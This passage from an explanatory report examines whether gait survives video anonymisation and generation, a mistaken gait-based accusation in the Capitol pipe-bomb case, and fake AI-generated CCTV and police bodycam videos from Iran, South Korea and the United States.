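Guessing would be right about 2% of the time. With MOSAIC, a face recogniser found the right clip only 4.9% of the time, so outline and movement identified people far more often than their faces did.

This result may not contradict those from Madrid and Shenzhen, where the walker was mostly unrecognisable in the clips, because the tests were very different. Chen and colleagues compared two halves of one recording, with the same camera and place, often the same action, and few candidates to choose from. Their test also seems to have been easy for software that recognises people by appearance. Two such programs matched 63.8% and 77.2% of ReGenHuman's clips, although Sun and colleagues had found hardly any matches with other software and footage. Some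 of the 70.2% for gait may therefore reflect the recording rather than the walk. A second set of clips, filmed with camera glasses in a Vienna museum, does not settle the question, because the gait recogniser could match only 18.8% of the unaltered ones.

The anonymisers also have an advantage over the animation models in preserving gait. MOSAIC, for instance, draws the new person inside the outline of the old one, and Chen and colleagues note that this outline still carries body shape. An animation model that starts from a stranger's photograph has to fit the movement to a different body. MOSAIC probably had the lower score partly because it got people's movements wrong, which hid their gait. On a measure of how closely the new person's pose follows the original, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.54, compared with 0.88 for ReGenHuman.

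*StablePrivacy* (Bharadwaj, Danier and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test of its own anonymiser, which searched the whole test portion of MARS, a large pedestrian dataset. The test used two versions of one silhouette recogniser, each trained on different footage. The first version identified the right person in 24.7% of the original walks and 13.0% of the anonymised ones. The second version's rate fell from 22.4% to 12.8%. An older anonymiser, DeepPrivacy2, preserved slightly more of the gait, with rates of 15.0% and 13.6%.

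The recogniser was already weak before the software redrew everyone, but it kept more than half of its accuracy afterwards. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that gait can still reveal identity in any method that preserves pose. They also tried Wan2.2-Animate, a much newer model than the four in the December 2025 study, in the mode that replaces one person with another. They measured how useful its clips were for training action-recognition software, but did not run the gait recogniser on them.

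Given these studies, we can't safely assume that generated video always destroys the walker's gait. But they do not show that a current animation model, given a photograph of one person and a video of another, would preserve the gait in the video. Even if a model did, it would help an impostor only if the video showed the person being impersonated. Newer models also have trouble keeping people distinct in clips with several people. In the comparison in *WeLike2Party!*, Wan-Animate-2 (Wang and colleagues) often blended different people into a single figure.

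### Virtual doubles built from recorded walks

A 3D character can follow a recorded walk much more closely than a generated video does. For *BarbieGait*, Cai, Hou and colleagues (2026) filmed 521 people with six synchronised cameras and built a virtual double of each, with matching limb lengths, body shape and movements. They then dressed every double in 100 outfits to train and test gait recognisers on changes of clothing, which are expensive to film. All participants consented, and the raw recordings remain private.

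The doubles' joints were on average 12.2 millimetres from their positions in the team's own 3D reconstruction of each walk, and the joint angles were off by 0.02 degrees. These figures don't show whether a recogniser would match the double with ordinary footage of the real person. Training a recogniser on the doubles before training it on real footage improved its result from 94.8% to 95.8% on a real collection with changes of clothing, which is some indirect evidence that the synthetic walks resemble real ones.

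Clothing also affected how often the doubles were recognised, even when the walk stayed the same. DeepGaitV2 recognised 85.4% of doubles in thin clothes and 47.9% of those in the bulkiest ones. SkeletonGait fell from 91.4% to 56.1%, even though skeleton data is supposed to exclude clothing. Thick clothes probably hid the joints from the software that locates them. On the real clothing collection, SkeletonGait scored 63.5% and DeepGaitV2 scored 92.9%. Skeleton data helps separate movement from appearance, but it does not make a recogniser more accurate in general.

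Cai and colleagues needed cooperative participants and a purpose-built studio, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence of what someone could do with a few seconds of phone or security footage.

### Avatars and virtual reality

Virtual reality headsets have to record their users' movements constantly to work. Users who change their avatar and username still move the same way, so they may still be identifiable, though many assume the change makes them anonymous. *SoK* (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 papers on what can be learned from this motion data, 100 of which had appeared since August 2022. The papers describe ways to infer users' identity, demographic characteristics and health from how they move.

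The idea that movement alone can identify someone is much older than VR headsets. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (2023) describes a 1977 experiment by Cutting and Kozlowski in which people saw only eight moving points attached to a walker's body. They recognised their friends 38% of the time, compared with about 17% expected from guessing among the six people in the study.

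The 2023 paper extended this to more than 50,000 users, using software to tell them apart by how they moved their heads and hands. Headsets and controllers typically track only the head and two hands, so this is not gait recognition in the usual sense. It shows that movement can be highly distinctive even without the legs, at least when sensors on the body measure it precisely. *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (2026) uses a smaller but more varied set of recordings, from 71 people who played the game *Half-Life: Alyx* in two separate sessions. They walked, fought and solved puzzles, which is closer to ordinary use than repeating a single task.

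Someone may not need to break into a system to get motion data. Ibragimov and colleagues point out that the headset maker has it, app developers can receive it, and other users can film an avatar and recover its movements from the video. Some people also publish their own recordings, and one research collection contains public uploads from about 105,000 users. Data recovered from a filmed avatar is likely to be less precise than data from the sensors, so the results for 50,000 users do not directly apply to someone who has only a screen recording.

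An avatar that copies its user's tracked movements doesn't rely on motion estimated from video, as an animated photograph does. This may be why avatars in virtual reality preserve identity so much better than the December 2025 clips did.

In facial animation, the same effect can be used defensively. Talking-head avatars show one person's face moving as another person's does. Many are legitimate, so showing that a video is synthetic does not establish misuse. *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing* (2026) describes a method intended to verify from the facial movements who is driving the avatar, and so whether that person has permission to use it. The method depends on the animation preserving the driver's mannerisms, and the full-body models of 2025 mostly failed to preserve the driver's gait.

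## A mistaken gait match in the Capitol pipe-bomb case

In November 2025 the conservative American site Blaze News reported that a former police officer, Shauni Kerkhoff, walked like the person who had planted two pipe bombs in Washington. The FBI has since cleared Kerkhoff and arrested someone else. Nobody had copied her walk or used synthetic footage, but a weak gait comparison was enough to do her serious harm.

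### The accusation

On the evening of 5 January 2021, someone in a grey hooded top and a face mask left the bombs near the headquarters of the Democratic and Republican parties. Officers found both unexploded the next day, around the time a crowd stormed the Capitol. For almost five years the FBI could not identify the person. The hood and mask hid the face, so the walk was one of the few personal traits anyone could study.

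Blaze News' *Former Capitol Police officer a forensic match for Jan. 6 pipe bomber* (8 November 2025) reported that a computer program had rated Kerkhoff's walk a 94% match with the suspect's, using measurements such as knee bend, hip extension, step length and speed. The footage of Kerkhoff came from police cameras at the Capitol on 6 January, when she was on duty there, and from a soccer match in 2017. The analyst who ran the program put the match closer to 98%, because of similarities he had noticed by eye. Two other people agreed after viewing the videos and the program's results.

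Outsiders could not check any of this. The article named neither the program nor the analyst. The clip of the suspect was a smoother version of a scene that the FBI had already released, and Blaze News said only that it came from another source. Straight Arrow News pointed out in *Conservative publication identified a suspect in Jan. 6 pipe bomb case* that Blaze News did not publish the clip. The article also gave no scores for anyone else, so readers could not tell whether 94% was exceptional or whether many of the officers on duty that day would have scored about as high.

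The supporting opinions were not independent either, because everyone who gave one had seen the program's result. Kerkhoff was also not chosen at random. According to Law&Crime's *Fired 'investigative reporter' behind 'made up' Jan. 6 bombshell*, Steve Baker, one of the two reporters, later told the New York Times that he had simply been looking at two people on video with a similar gait. If someone picks a candidate because her walk looks like the suspect's, a high similarity score is much weaker evidence than it seems. In the experiments with white overalls, choosing lookalikes was enough to raise false accepts.

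### What happened to Kerkhoff

The harm began before the article came out. Blaze News had approached intelligence officials about its findings two weeks earlier. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, then drafted a classified memo naming Kerkhoff, according to a CBS News report that Straight Arrow News summarises.

Kerkhoff describes what followed in a lawsuit, and The Bulwark's *Lawsuit* details her allegations. She says two FBI agents questioned her on 6 November at the CIA, where she worked in security, about "online chatter" linking her to the bombs. The CIA put her on leave. Agents with guns drawn then searched her home with bomb-sniffing dogs while a helicopter flew overhead, and the FBI gave her a polygraph test that lasted into the early hours. The FBI declined to comment on the lawsuit. After the article appeared,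 she hid for two weeks with a loaded gun within reach, according to the suit, as quoted in The Independent's *Federal cop sues right-wing outlet the Blaze after they falsely accused her*.

As her alibi, she showed prosecutors a video of herself at home, playing with her dog while the suspect was planting the bombs. A few weeks later she was back at work.

On 4 December the FBI arrested Brian Cole Jr. of Woodbridge, Virginia. Authorities said they had identified him from phone records and other evidence, Newsday reported. Blaze News retracted its article but said its sources stood by their account. The company fired Baker in April 2026, according to The Bulwark. He and his co-author, Joseph Hanneman, still maintain that Cole is the wrong man.

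### The defamation suit and the criminal case

Kerkhoff sued Blaze Media, the two reporters and their new publication, Veritas Regnat, on 21 April 2026. The complaint contains six counts of defamation, four of them against Blaze Media, and leaves the amount of damages to be decided at trial. Kerkhoff argues that the reporters distorted the facts to fit a story they already believed. The case is in federal court in Virginia before Judge Rossie Alston, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ex-Capitol Police officer sues Blaze* (2026).

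Blaze Media's lawyer, Michael Grygiel, calls the suit meritless. He argues that the article was valid reporting on a matter of public concern, and that the First Amendment and Virginia's anti-SLAPP law protect it. Anti-SLAPP laws are meant to stop people from using lawsuits to silence public debate. Grygiel also cites a claim by Cole's lawyers that Kerkhoff was under FBI surveillance and failed the polygraph test two days before publication.

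That claim comes from the defence team of the man now charged with the crime. Blaze News' *Former Capitol Police Officer Shauni Kerkhoff files lawsuit against Blaze Media* (2026) notes that Kerkhoff's complaint confirms she took the test but does not mention a result. Blaze News has itself reported that the FBI officially cleared her.

The complaint also accuses the reporters of circular reasoning, alleging that their work caused the FBI to investigate Kerkhoff and that they then presented the investigation as independent support for their accusation. In a filing of 28 August 2026, federal prosecutors also wrote that the FBI had looked into Kerkhoff only because of the Blaze story, and that it had found "zero evidence connecting Kerkhoff in any way" to the bombs, according to Raw Story's *MAGA official suffers humiliation as DOJ obliterates high-profile pipe bomb case* (2026). FBI agents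 questioned her two days before publication, but by then Baker had shared his findings with officials and begun to talk about them on a podcast.

The prosecutors were responding to Cole's lawyers, who had asked the court for subpoenas concerning Kerkhoff. The retracted accusation had become part of Cole's case, and the Justice Department was still rebutting it nine months after the article appeared.

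Cole has pleaded not guilty. According to the Associated Press' *Judge sets February trial for man charged with planting pipe bombs* (2026), the four counts against him are that he moved explosives across state lines, meant to use them maliciously, committed an armed act of terrorism and tried to use weapons of mass destruction. Prosecutors say he kept bomb components and confessed in a recorded interview. In late September his lawyers asked the judge to exclude everything he told the FBI after his arrest. They argue that agents kept him away from a judge until he broke down, according to Raw Story's *FBI kept alleged DC pipe bomber from judge until mental break* (2026). Judge Amir Ali has set the trial for 16 February 2027, according to ABC Audio's *Trial for alleged Jan. 6 pipe bomber set for February* (2026).

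### Why a 94% match is not a 94% chance of guilt

A match score measures how similar two walks are, on a scale chosen by whoever designed the program. Two people of similar height who walk at a similar speed will have many measurements in common, so a high score may not be unusual. The article did not report the two figures needed to turn the score into evidence about identity: how often two clips of the same person score at least 94%, and how often clips of two different people do, which is the false match rate.

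The chance that a match is correct also depends on how many people could have been in the footage. Suppose, for illustration, that the false match rate is 1% and the suspect could be any of 500,000 adults in a city. If the police ran the program on all of them, it would match about 5,000 innocent people, plus the suspect if it never missed. If the police knew nothing else about a person who matched, the chance that this person was the suspect would be about 1 in 5,000, or 0.02%.

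Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

odds after the match = odds before the match × (chance that the right person matches ÷ chance that an innocent person matches)

Before the match, the odds that a particular resident is the suspect are 1 to 499,999. The fraction in brackets is 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100. Multiplying the odds by 100 raises them only to about 1 to 5,000, because they were so low to begin with.

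With a smaller group of possible suspects, the same match is worth far more:

| People who could be in the footage | Innocent people expected to match | Chance that a matching person is the right one |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 5,000 | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 84% |

These figures assume that the suspect is in the group and that no other evidence points to anyone. The last row could describe a theft from a locked building that 20 people had keys to. Gait might be quite useful there, but a 16% chance of having the wrong person is far too high for a conviction.

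A match in the city of 500,000 would mean a 94% chance of having the right person only if the false match rate were about one in eight million. The recogniser in the overalls experiments had an equal error rate of 4% in a purpose-built tunnel, so even a rate of 1% may be optimistic for a masked person filmed by a street camera at night.

Blaze News claimed to have other reasons for suspecting Kerkhoff, and it did not pick her at random from the whole city. Real evidence against her would have raised the odds that she was the person in the footage, even before the gait match was considered. But these reasons included her height, slight limp and manner of walking, which largely repeat the gait comparison. A limp could be informative if it were rare and clearly visible in both sets of footage, but the article did not say how many other people would show one.

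A related error is the prosecutor's fallacy, the mistake of treating the chance that an innocent person would match as the chance that a matching person is innocent. In the city example, this would mean taking the 1% false match rate as proof that a matching person was 99% likely to be guilty. Reading the Blaze score as a probability of guilt is a worse mistake, because the score was not even an error rate.

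### How reliable are the experts?

A British court first admitted forensic gait analysis as expert evidence in 2000. In light of the Blaze article, The Debrief's *How Reliable Is Forensic Gait Analysis?* describes a May 2025 review by University of Seville researchers, which covered nine observational studies from 1999 to 2024.

The review compares two techniques. One measures the angles of joints such as the hip and ankle. In the other, a trained specialist watches the footage for traits such as arm swing, step rhythm and how the feet turn. Measured angles gave useful results in the laboratory but inconsistent ones in real conditions, where lighting, resolution and camera position vary. Findings also conflicted on whether angles can identify someone whose mood or clothing has changed. The reviewers considered trained observation more reliable.

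The program in the Kerkhoff case seems to have relied mostly on the first technique, since its inputs included knee bend and hip extension. The analyst's 98% figure relied partly on the second. But the reviewers' favourable verdict was on observation by trained biomechanical experts, and nobody can check an anonymous analyst's training.

Even trained experts are not very consistent. One of the best-known methods is the Sheffield Features of Gait Tool, developed by the British forensic scientist Ivan Birch. Analysts using it reached the same judgment on seeing the same walk again about 79% of the time (repeatability), and different analysts agreed with each other 73% of the time (reproducibility).

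The walkers in that test were computer-generated avatars, which was a sensible way to check consistency because every analyst had an unobstructed view of the same movement. Real footage is usually dimmer and shot from a worse angle, so analysts would probably agree less often in casework. The two percentages also do not measure how often the analysts were right. Two experts may describe a walk the same way and both attribute it to the wrong person, particularly if they do not know how many other people walk like that.

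The Seville researchers conclude that an expert cannot tell a court that nobody else has a similar gait, and note that a small group of authors produced much of the research. The Debrief adds that none of the nine studies was a randomised controlled trial. This seems a less serious objection, because such trials are mainly used to test treatments. It would be more useful to test analysts on real security footage of people whose identities the testers know, without telling the analysts which person is the suspect, and count their mistakes.

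According to Straight Arrow News, the American Bar Association said in 2023 that gait analysis can corroborate other evidence once investigators have a suspect, but cannot identify the suspect or provide conclusive proof. Britain's Chartered Society of Forensic Sciences accepts gait analysis only as supporting evidence, and only when qualified podiatry specialists interpret it.

### Police use

Police in the Indian city of Nagpur recently said they had identified a suspect by his walk in footage from more than 80 cameras, with help from AI tools and "technical data". A man had attacked an 82-year-old woman in her home with a wooden club on 16 October 2026, and the police arrested the 35-year-old suspect within four days. According to The Hitavada's *Walking style analysis helps cops nab attacker* (2026), they also said that he often changed his clothes or disguise to avoid recognition.

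It makes sense for police to examine the walk of someone who keeps changing clothes, but gait-recognition software also makes more mistakes when clothing changes. The newspaper does not report which tools the police used or how much the walk contributed compared with the technical data. An arrest also does not establish guilt, so the case is weak evidence that the method was accurate.

Footage from 80 cameras might still have made the comparison more useful than the one in Washington. Investigators who can follow a figure from one camera to the next may narrow the search from a whole city to the people who passed those cameras at about the right time. The calculation is then closer to the lower rows of the table. Investigators who use a match as a lead can also look for evidence that contradicts it before they accuse anyone. Blaze News published Kerkhoff's name before the evidence that cleared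 her became public.

### Framing a person, or exposing a fake

Kerkhoff's experience suggests that a fabricated walk would not need to be accurate to hurt the person it was meant to frame. Few readers could judge the Blaze comparison, and the FBI began responding before the accusation was public. Someone might not need to spoof a gait recogniser to cause a frightening search and weeks of suspicion.

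A conviction would be much harder to obtain. Even a perfect copy of someone's stride would only make them one of many people who might match, and other evidence could contradict it. Kerkhoff was fortunate to have a video from the right evening. An innocent person who was home alone with their phone off and no recording would have more trouble. A video alibi also depends on people believing the video, and courts now have to consider that some videos are fabricated.

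Gait is also a weak tool for exposing fakes, because genuine clips often fail to match. If software found a mismatch in every fake clip and in half of all genuine ones, a mismatch would raise the probability that a clip is fake from 50% to only 67%. An expert who finds a mismatch faces the same problem, since the person may have been tired or wearing different shoes.

The comparison would be more informative for a public figure with hours of genuine footage covering different days, shoes and camera angles. An expert could then measure how much that person's walk normally varies and check whether the disputed clip falls outside that range.

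## The fake security-camera video of the Evin prison strike

Comparing gaits does not help detect a fake video of a building. On 23 June 2025, Israeli aircraft bombed Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. During the attack, a six-second black-and-white clip appeared online that looked like security-camera footage of the prison gate blowing up. The clip was almost certainly fake, but Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, shared it. The New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD used it and then withdrew it, according to DW's *Fact check* (2025).

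The clip's maker needed a convincing gate and explosion but hardly any human movement, so it did not matter that video generators struggle to reproduce a person's walk.

### How the clip spread

The Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital threats to human rights, linked the clip to a network of more than 50 fake X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) call the network PRISONBREAK and take the posting time from X's data. The table combines their timeline with two posts by the BBC's fact-checking team, converted to Tehran time.

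| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:17 | The strikes begin |
| 11:52 | An account in the network first mentions an explosion at Evin |
| 12:05 | Another account in the network posts the clip |
| 12:06 | A user with no known link to the network posts a video that appears to show the aftermath |
| 12:09 | An account that may be linked to the network posts a different AI-generated video, of the prison burning |
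| 12:18 | The strikes end |
| 12:36 | The network starts urging people to go to the prison and free the prisoners |
| 15:38 | BBC Verify describes the clip as authenticated |
| 20:04 | BBC Verify says that the clip may be AI-generated and is under review |

Fittarelli and colleagues conclude that the network probably knew about the strike beforehand and had prepared its material. The clip alone is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because it appeared 48 minutes after the first strike and animating an existing photograph would probably take much less time. The researchers accept that a professional team could conceivably have made it that fast. But the network also posted a second, professionally edited video about the prison within an hour of the last strike, which makes preparation more likely.

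The evidence that the accounts belonged to one network is stronger. They had existed since 2023 but published 99.5% of their posts after January 2025. About half seem to have registered with the same uncommon email domain, and their activity roughly followed office hours.

Fittarelli and colleagues say they cannot settle who ran them, but consider an Israeli government agency or its contractor most likely. They rate an American agency as less likely, partly because Sa'ar shared the clip. His sharing it is weak evidence, since Iranian state media also ran the clip, presumably without having made it.

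The network may not have been the first to post the clip. Taouk and Hair (2025), of the Australian broadcaster ABC, report that the forensics company GetReal traced the earliest version to a Telegram channel called "Iran Human Rights Society". Amnesty International's *IRAN* (2025) also places the first copies on Persian-language Telegram channels, but Amnesty could not find the original source. Neither account gives a time for the Telegram posts, so the 12:05 time applies only to the network's post on X.

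### Signs that the footage was fake

The best evidence that the video is fake is an old photograph of the gate, which DW found in a Persian-language Voice of America article from May 2023. GetReal matched the photograph to the clip's first frame. Both show the same tiles missing from the wall and the same shrubs bare, as they would be in winter, although the strike took place in June and pictures of the real damage show trees in leaf. *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025) traces the gate image to an article from 2021 instead. Either date would make the image at least two years older than the strike.

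The clip itself contains other clues that it is fake. Taouk and Hair noticed that the straight lines of a door wobble after the blast. Experts told CBS News that the sign above the door was wrong and the explosion was inconsistent, but the article, *AI-generated videos are fueling falsehoods about Iran-Israel conflict, researchers say*, does not explain either fault. A label in the corner reads "CAMERA 07" in English, though most people in Iran speak Persian. This is a weaker clue, because imported security equipment may well display English text.

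The photograph is strong evidence that no camera recorded this scene on 23 June. It is weaker evidence of how the forger made the clip, since ordinary editing software could have added an explosion to a still picture. Amnesty International says only that someone digitally manipulated the footage, probably using an old photograph. Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of GetReal, told ABC that the quality was too poor for proper forensic analysis. He thought it more likely that someone had used an AI image-to-video generator, but still wrote "if this video is, in fact, fake".

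Alimardani and Gregory, who work for the human rights group WITNESS, judge the clip likely to be AI-generated. The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a pool of experts that WITNESS runs, supported that finding. Fittarelli and colleagues, writing in October, call the clip AI-generated without qualification. They are probably right, because a rigid door that wobbles is a typical generator fault and would be an odd mistake for a human editor. But the evidence that the clip is fake is stronger than the evidence that AI made it.

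### Why newsrooms believed it

BBC Verify said it had done its "normal geolocation and recency checks" before publishing. Geolocation compares the place in a video with known pictures of that place. A recency check looks for signs that the footage is old, such as an earlier copy online. These checks catch the most common kind of misleading war video, real footage from another place or an earlier date. But a clip newly generated from a photograph of the actual gate will pass the geolocation check, and it has no earlier copy to find.

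The photograph was online, but DW points out that removing the colour makes a reverse image search harder. In its first post, BBC Verify also used the sign above the entrance to identify the prison, and this may be the sign that CBS News' experts considered wrong.

Checking whether the strike had happened would not have exposed the clip either. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images and ground footage confirms that the strike destroyed the main gate. The clip may also have seemed independently confirmed because Iranian media and an Israeli minister, from opposing sides, had both published it, but both could have copied the same file.

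The BBC removed the clip about four and a half hours after BBC Verify had called it authenticated. In a correction to its main article, *Israel says it struck Tehran's Evin prison and Fordo access routes*, the BBC listed the checks the clip had passed and said it now suspected AI had been used. The New York Times wrote that the clip "appears to have been digitally manipulated" and that the paper had removed references to it. The BBC's correction is more useful to other newsrooms because it shows which checks were not enough. The network later put the clip into a fake BBC Persian news bulletin, which the BBC had to disown.

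Newsrooms have made similar mistakes under less pressure. The German broadcaster ZDF showed an unlabelled video from the generator Sora in an evening news report on American immigration raids, then removed it and apologised, according to heise online's *ZDF*. DW reports that AI-manipulated photographs from an Iranian agency reached newsrooms through a chain of international picture agencies. German law generally allows news outlets to rely on material that agencies have verified, so a mistake early in the chain can spread widely.

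### What the clip did

The clip was misleading about the attack even though the gate really was destroyed. It showed what looked like a precise strike on the entrance, but the bombs hit at least six places in the prison complex during visiting hours. According to Iranian authorities, the bombs killed at least 80 people, including a five-year-old boy. Sa'ar posted the clip with the words "Long live freedom" in Spanish. Human Rights Watch (2025) found that Israeli ministers first presented the strike as an attack on a repressive institution, without claiming there were military targets inside. The clip fitted that message much better than pictures of injured visitors would have.

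The network's next posts, which could have led to deaths, told people in Tehran that the area around the prison was safe and that they should go there to free the prisoners. The posts got almost no response online, except for one with a video that reached 46,000 views, and Fittarelli and colleagues say the attempt failed. There is no evidence that anyone was hurt because they believed the clip.

### Why the CCTV format helps a forger

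People forgive faults in security footage that would make them suspicious of a phone video. They expect it to be blurred, colourless and silent, so the forger does not have to produce fine detail, natural colours or a believable soundtrack. They also expect the camera to stay still, so a generator that starts from one photograph can keep the original background and does not have to invent parts of the scene that the photograph doesn't show.

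Viewers also may not expect a named witness, because it seems normal for the source of a supposed security-camera leak to stay anonymous. When someone films a bombing on a phone, a journalist can ask them where they were standing and what they saw.

The poor quality also hampers experts, as Farid found with the Evin clip, and it can cast doubt on genuine recordings. On 15 June 2025 Iranian state media circulated a video, filmed from a CCTV screen, of a bombed street in Tajrish, a neighbourhood in northern Tehran. The strike and its civilian casualties were real, but Alimardani and Gregory report that experts disagreed about whether the video was authentic. Members of the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force found evidence of AI, while Farid and BBC Verify found no conclusive signs of fakery.

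The format has one disadvantage for a forger, because a real security camera has an owner, a fixed position and, usually, hours of footage from before and after the event. An investigator can ask for these details and the footage, or for a digitally signed original if the camera makes one. In Tehran that June, with bombs falling and the internet heavily restricted, foreign journalists had little chance of getting any of it.

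### The December 2025 clips of Iranian bases

Human movement mattered more in a compilation of four clips that an Instagram account posted on 1 December 2025. The clips showed explosions inside what seemed to be Iranian military control rooms. *Scenes Do Not Show Israeli Attack on Iranian Sites* (Abo Marq, 2025) reports that the caption described them as Israeli missile strikes, and that later posts on X described the video as leaked footage of strikes on nuclear sites.

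The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact showed the clips to Farid and to Siwei Lyu, a media forensics expert at the University at Buffalo. Both found evidence of AI generation in the first, second and fourth clips. Farid pointed to faulty perspective in the rooms, and Lyu to a warped doorframe and a digital clock with meaningless symbols. Lyu also noted that one man's body warped and his hand jumped just before the explosion, while another man did not react to the blast.

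The third clip shows a uniformed man running across a room before an explosion. Farid found no evidence of AI generation in it, and Lyu said it lacked the unnatural motion typical of generated footage. Full Fact also noticed that the picture goes dark after the blast, whereas the cameras in the fakes keep recording.

Natural movement is only modest evidence that a clip is real, and it will weaken as generators improve. The third clip's broadcast history is stronger evidence. Schenk, in *Fact Check*, traced the clip to a longer video from an Iranian television station. An Iran analyst told The JC that the footage came from an air defence base in Tabriz, and that the station had used it in a programme about soldiers who stayed at their posts.

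Schenk's article also shows how easily a search for glitches can go wrong. Its list of suspicious details included the running man's shadow, which seemed to point the wrong way, and a desk that seemed to merge with the floor. Both details were in the genuine clip, and a clearer copy explained them. An automated detector rated the whole compilation 99.8% likely to contain AI-generated material, which was correct but did not show that one of the four clips was real.

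Schenk thinks the forger modelled the other clips on the real one. If so, anyone who recognised the real footage from television would have had a reason to trust the rest. The low quality of many copies also helped hide the fakes' faults, which Full Fact found much easier to see in the sharper Instagram version. Opponents of the Iranian government used the compilation to mock the government for broadcasting its own defeat.

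### Fake CCTV in 2026

Some of the fake security footage of 2026 was fairly harmless. According to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), people shared a video in October of a large bull shark beside a dock in Cape Coral, Florida, as real security footage, although its creator had labelled it as AI on TikTok and Facebook.

Fakes that show real people are more worrying. In September, social media users shared an AI-generated still image as CCTV footage of the late Indian actor Sushant Singh Rajput with three other film stars (Anika K, 2026, *AI-Generated Image Falsely Shared as CCTV Footage of Sushant Singh Rajput*). Such an image can show people at a meeting that never took place, and viewers can blame the blurry camera view for any face that looks slightly wrong.

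During the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, AI-generated videos and altered satellite images drew hundreds of millions of views, according to BBC Verify's analysis in UNB's *AI-generated misinformation about Iran war spreads widely online*. Many of their creators were trying to make money. The view count covers fakes of every kind, so it does not show how many people saw or believed fake CCTV footage.

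SBS's *'A massive reality check'* describes another fake from that war, a video of prisoners moving into Evin prison. The video almost misled Niv Sadrolodabaee, a journalist at the Australian broadcaster's Persian service. Sources had told Sadrolodabaee of concerns that political prisoners were being mistreated, and the video matched that story.

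## Fake police bodycam videos in South Korea and the United States

Unlike the Evin clip, a fake police bodycam video depends on human movement, because it shows people arguing, struggling and resisting arrest a few feet from the lens. Viewers expect a camera on an officer's chest to shake, which hides some of the faults. The format also has a ready audience. ABA Journal's *YouTubers abuse FOIA for arrest footage of young women* reports billions of views for YouTube channels that show young women under arrest, in real footage requested under freedom-of-information law.

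### The "Patrol 24 Hours" case

Fake bodycam clips of South Korean police began to appear on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok on 2 October 2025. By late December there were more than 50, according to Financial News' *Suppressing Civil Liberties* (2025). In one invented incident, a man who has been smoking in the hallway of an apartment block tells officers he is a former prosecutor. He shouts and lunges at them, and they force him to the ground by the neck. In another, officers bang on the car of a suspected drunk driver trying to get away.

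Many viewers believed the clips. One commenter asked, "Isn't this excessive force?", and an office worker said they learned the video was AI-generated only from other people's comments, according to Financial News' *Police Forcefully Subdue 'Former Prosecutor' Smoking in Apartment Hallway?* (2025). Police in the metropolitan area only began using more body cameras on 27 November, so most viewers had probably seen little real footage to compare the clips with.

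On 2 February 2026, police in northern Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, announced they had arrested a man in his 30s who ran a YouTube channel called "Patrol 24 Hours". His clips had drawn more than 30 million views across several platforms, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Not a Police Bodycam?*. One showed police arresting a rowdy Chinese national, and another showed them confronting a man in women's clothes in a women's changing room. The police said he used AI tools such as ChatGPT and Grok, and that his later clips were better than his crude early ones.

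The clips reportedly also led people to complain to the National Police Agency about force that no officer had used, but the evidence is weak. *YouTuber arrested after viral AI bodycam videos spark real police complaints*, a reposted news item, gives no number or example. It also reports more than 10 million views each for several clips, which is hard to reconcile with a total of a little over 30 million. The police cited the risk to public trust as the reason for the arrest, and The Asia Business Daily's report on their announcement does not mention complaints. The comments under the videos make some complaints likely, but there may have been only a handful.

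The police named one charge, a violation of the Framework Act on Telecommunications, which may not hold up in court. One provision of that law made it a crime to spread false information with intent to harm the public interest. The Constitutional Court struck it down in the 2010 Minerva case, about an anonymous economics blogger, and parliament has not replaced it. For that reason, Financial News doubted in December that anyone would be punished for the clips. But the police were considering a different kind of intent, that the operators spread falsehoods to benefit themselves or others, or to cause harm. Prosecutors may find it easier to prove that someone wanted to profit from millions of views than that they wanted to harm the public.

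The police also accuse the man of taking about 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for luring customers to an unlicensed futures-trading business, and of selling AI-generated pornography through a paid channel. These alleged offences are unrelated to the bodycam clips but may have influenced the decision to hold him in custody, so his detention is weak evidence that South Korea will jail someone for fake police videos alone.

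In July 2026, police in Busan sent a YouTuber in his 40s to prosecutors under the same telecommunications law, without detaining him, according to Seoul Shinmun's *잠실 시위서 중국인 경찰이 폭력* (2026). He had generated videos about topical issues, including one of supposed Chinese police officers attacking people at a protest in Seoul, and had earned more than 10 million won.

On 2 April 2026, the police said they had arrested one person in January over 54 fake bodycam videos and sent that person to prosecutors in custody, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Intensify Crackdown on Middle East Fake News*. The article does not name the channel, but the date and the number of clips fit "Patrol 24 Hours". No news outlet appears to have reported an indictment or a verdict since.

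### Generated, labelled and staged clips

Using AI to make a police video is a separate issue from failing to tell viewers that it is fiction. Three clips that the American fact-checking site Lead Stories examined in 2026 show why both matter.

| Clip | How someone made it | What the publisher disclosed | Main evidence that it was not real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers rescue a kidnapped boy at Orlando airport | AI | Nothing in the TikTok caption | Google's invisible watermark |
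| An officer orders a driver to open an armoured truck | AI | An AI label in the picture, and "fictional" in the page title | The publisher's own label |
| An officer coaches a nervous 16-year-old driver | Actors and a camera | A channel description that mentions re-enactments | A patrol car from a city that does not exist |

The airport video runs for three minutes, but only the first nine seconds contain full motion. After that, a narrator tells the story over a still frame that someone made shake slightly to look like video. Thompson, in *FAKE Bodycam Footage Shows Kidnapped Child Being Rescued At Orlando Airport*, found that the story dated the rescue to July 2019, while the timestamp in the picture read January 2026. A woman's foot also seemed to pass through a suitcase as she walked. Google's verification tool detected the company's SynthID watermark in both the picture and the sound.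 Using only nine seconds of movement gives a forger few chances to make a visible mistake, and narration can supply the rest of the story.

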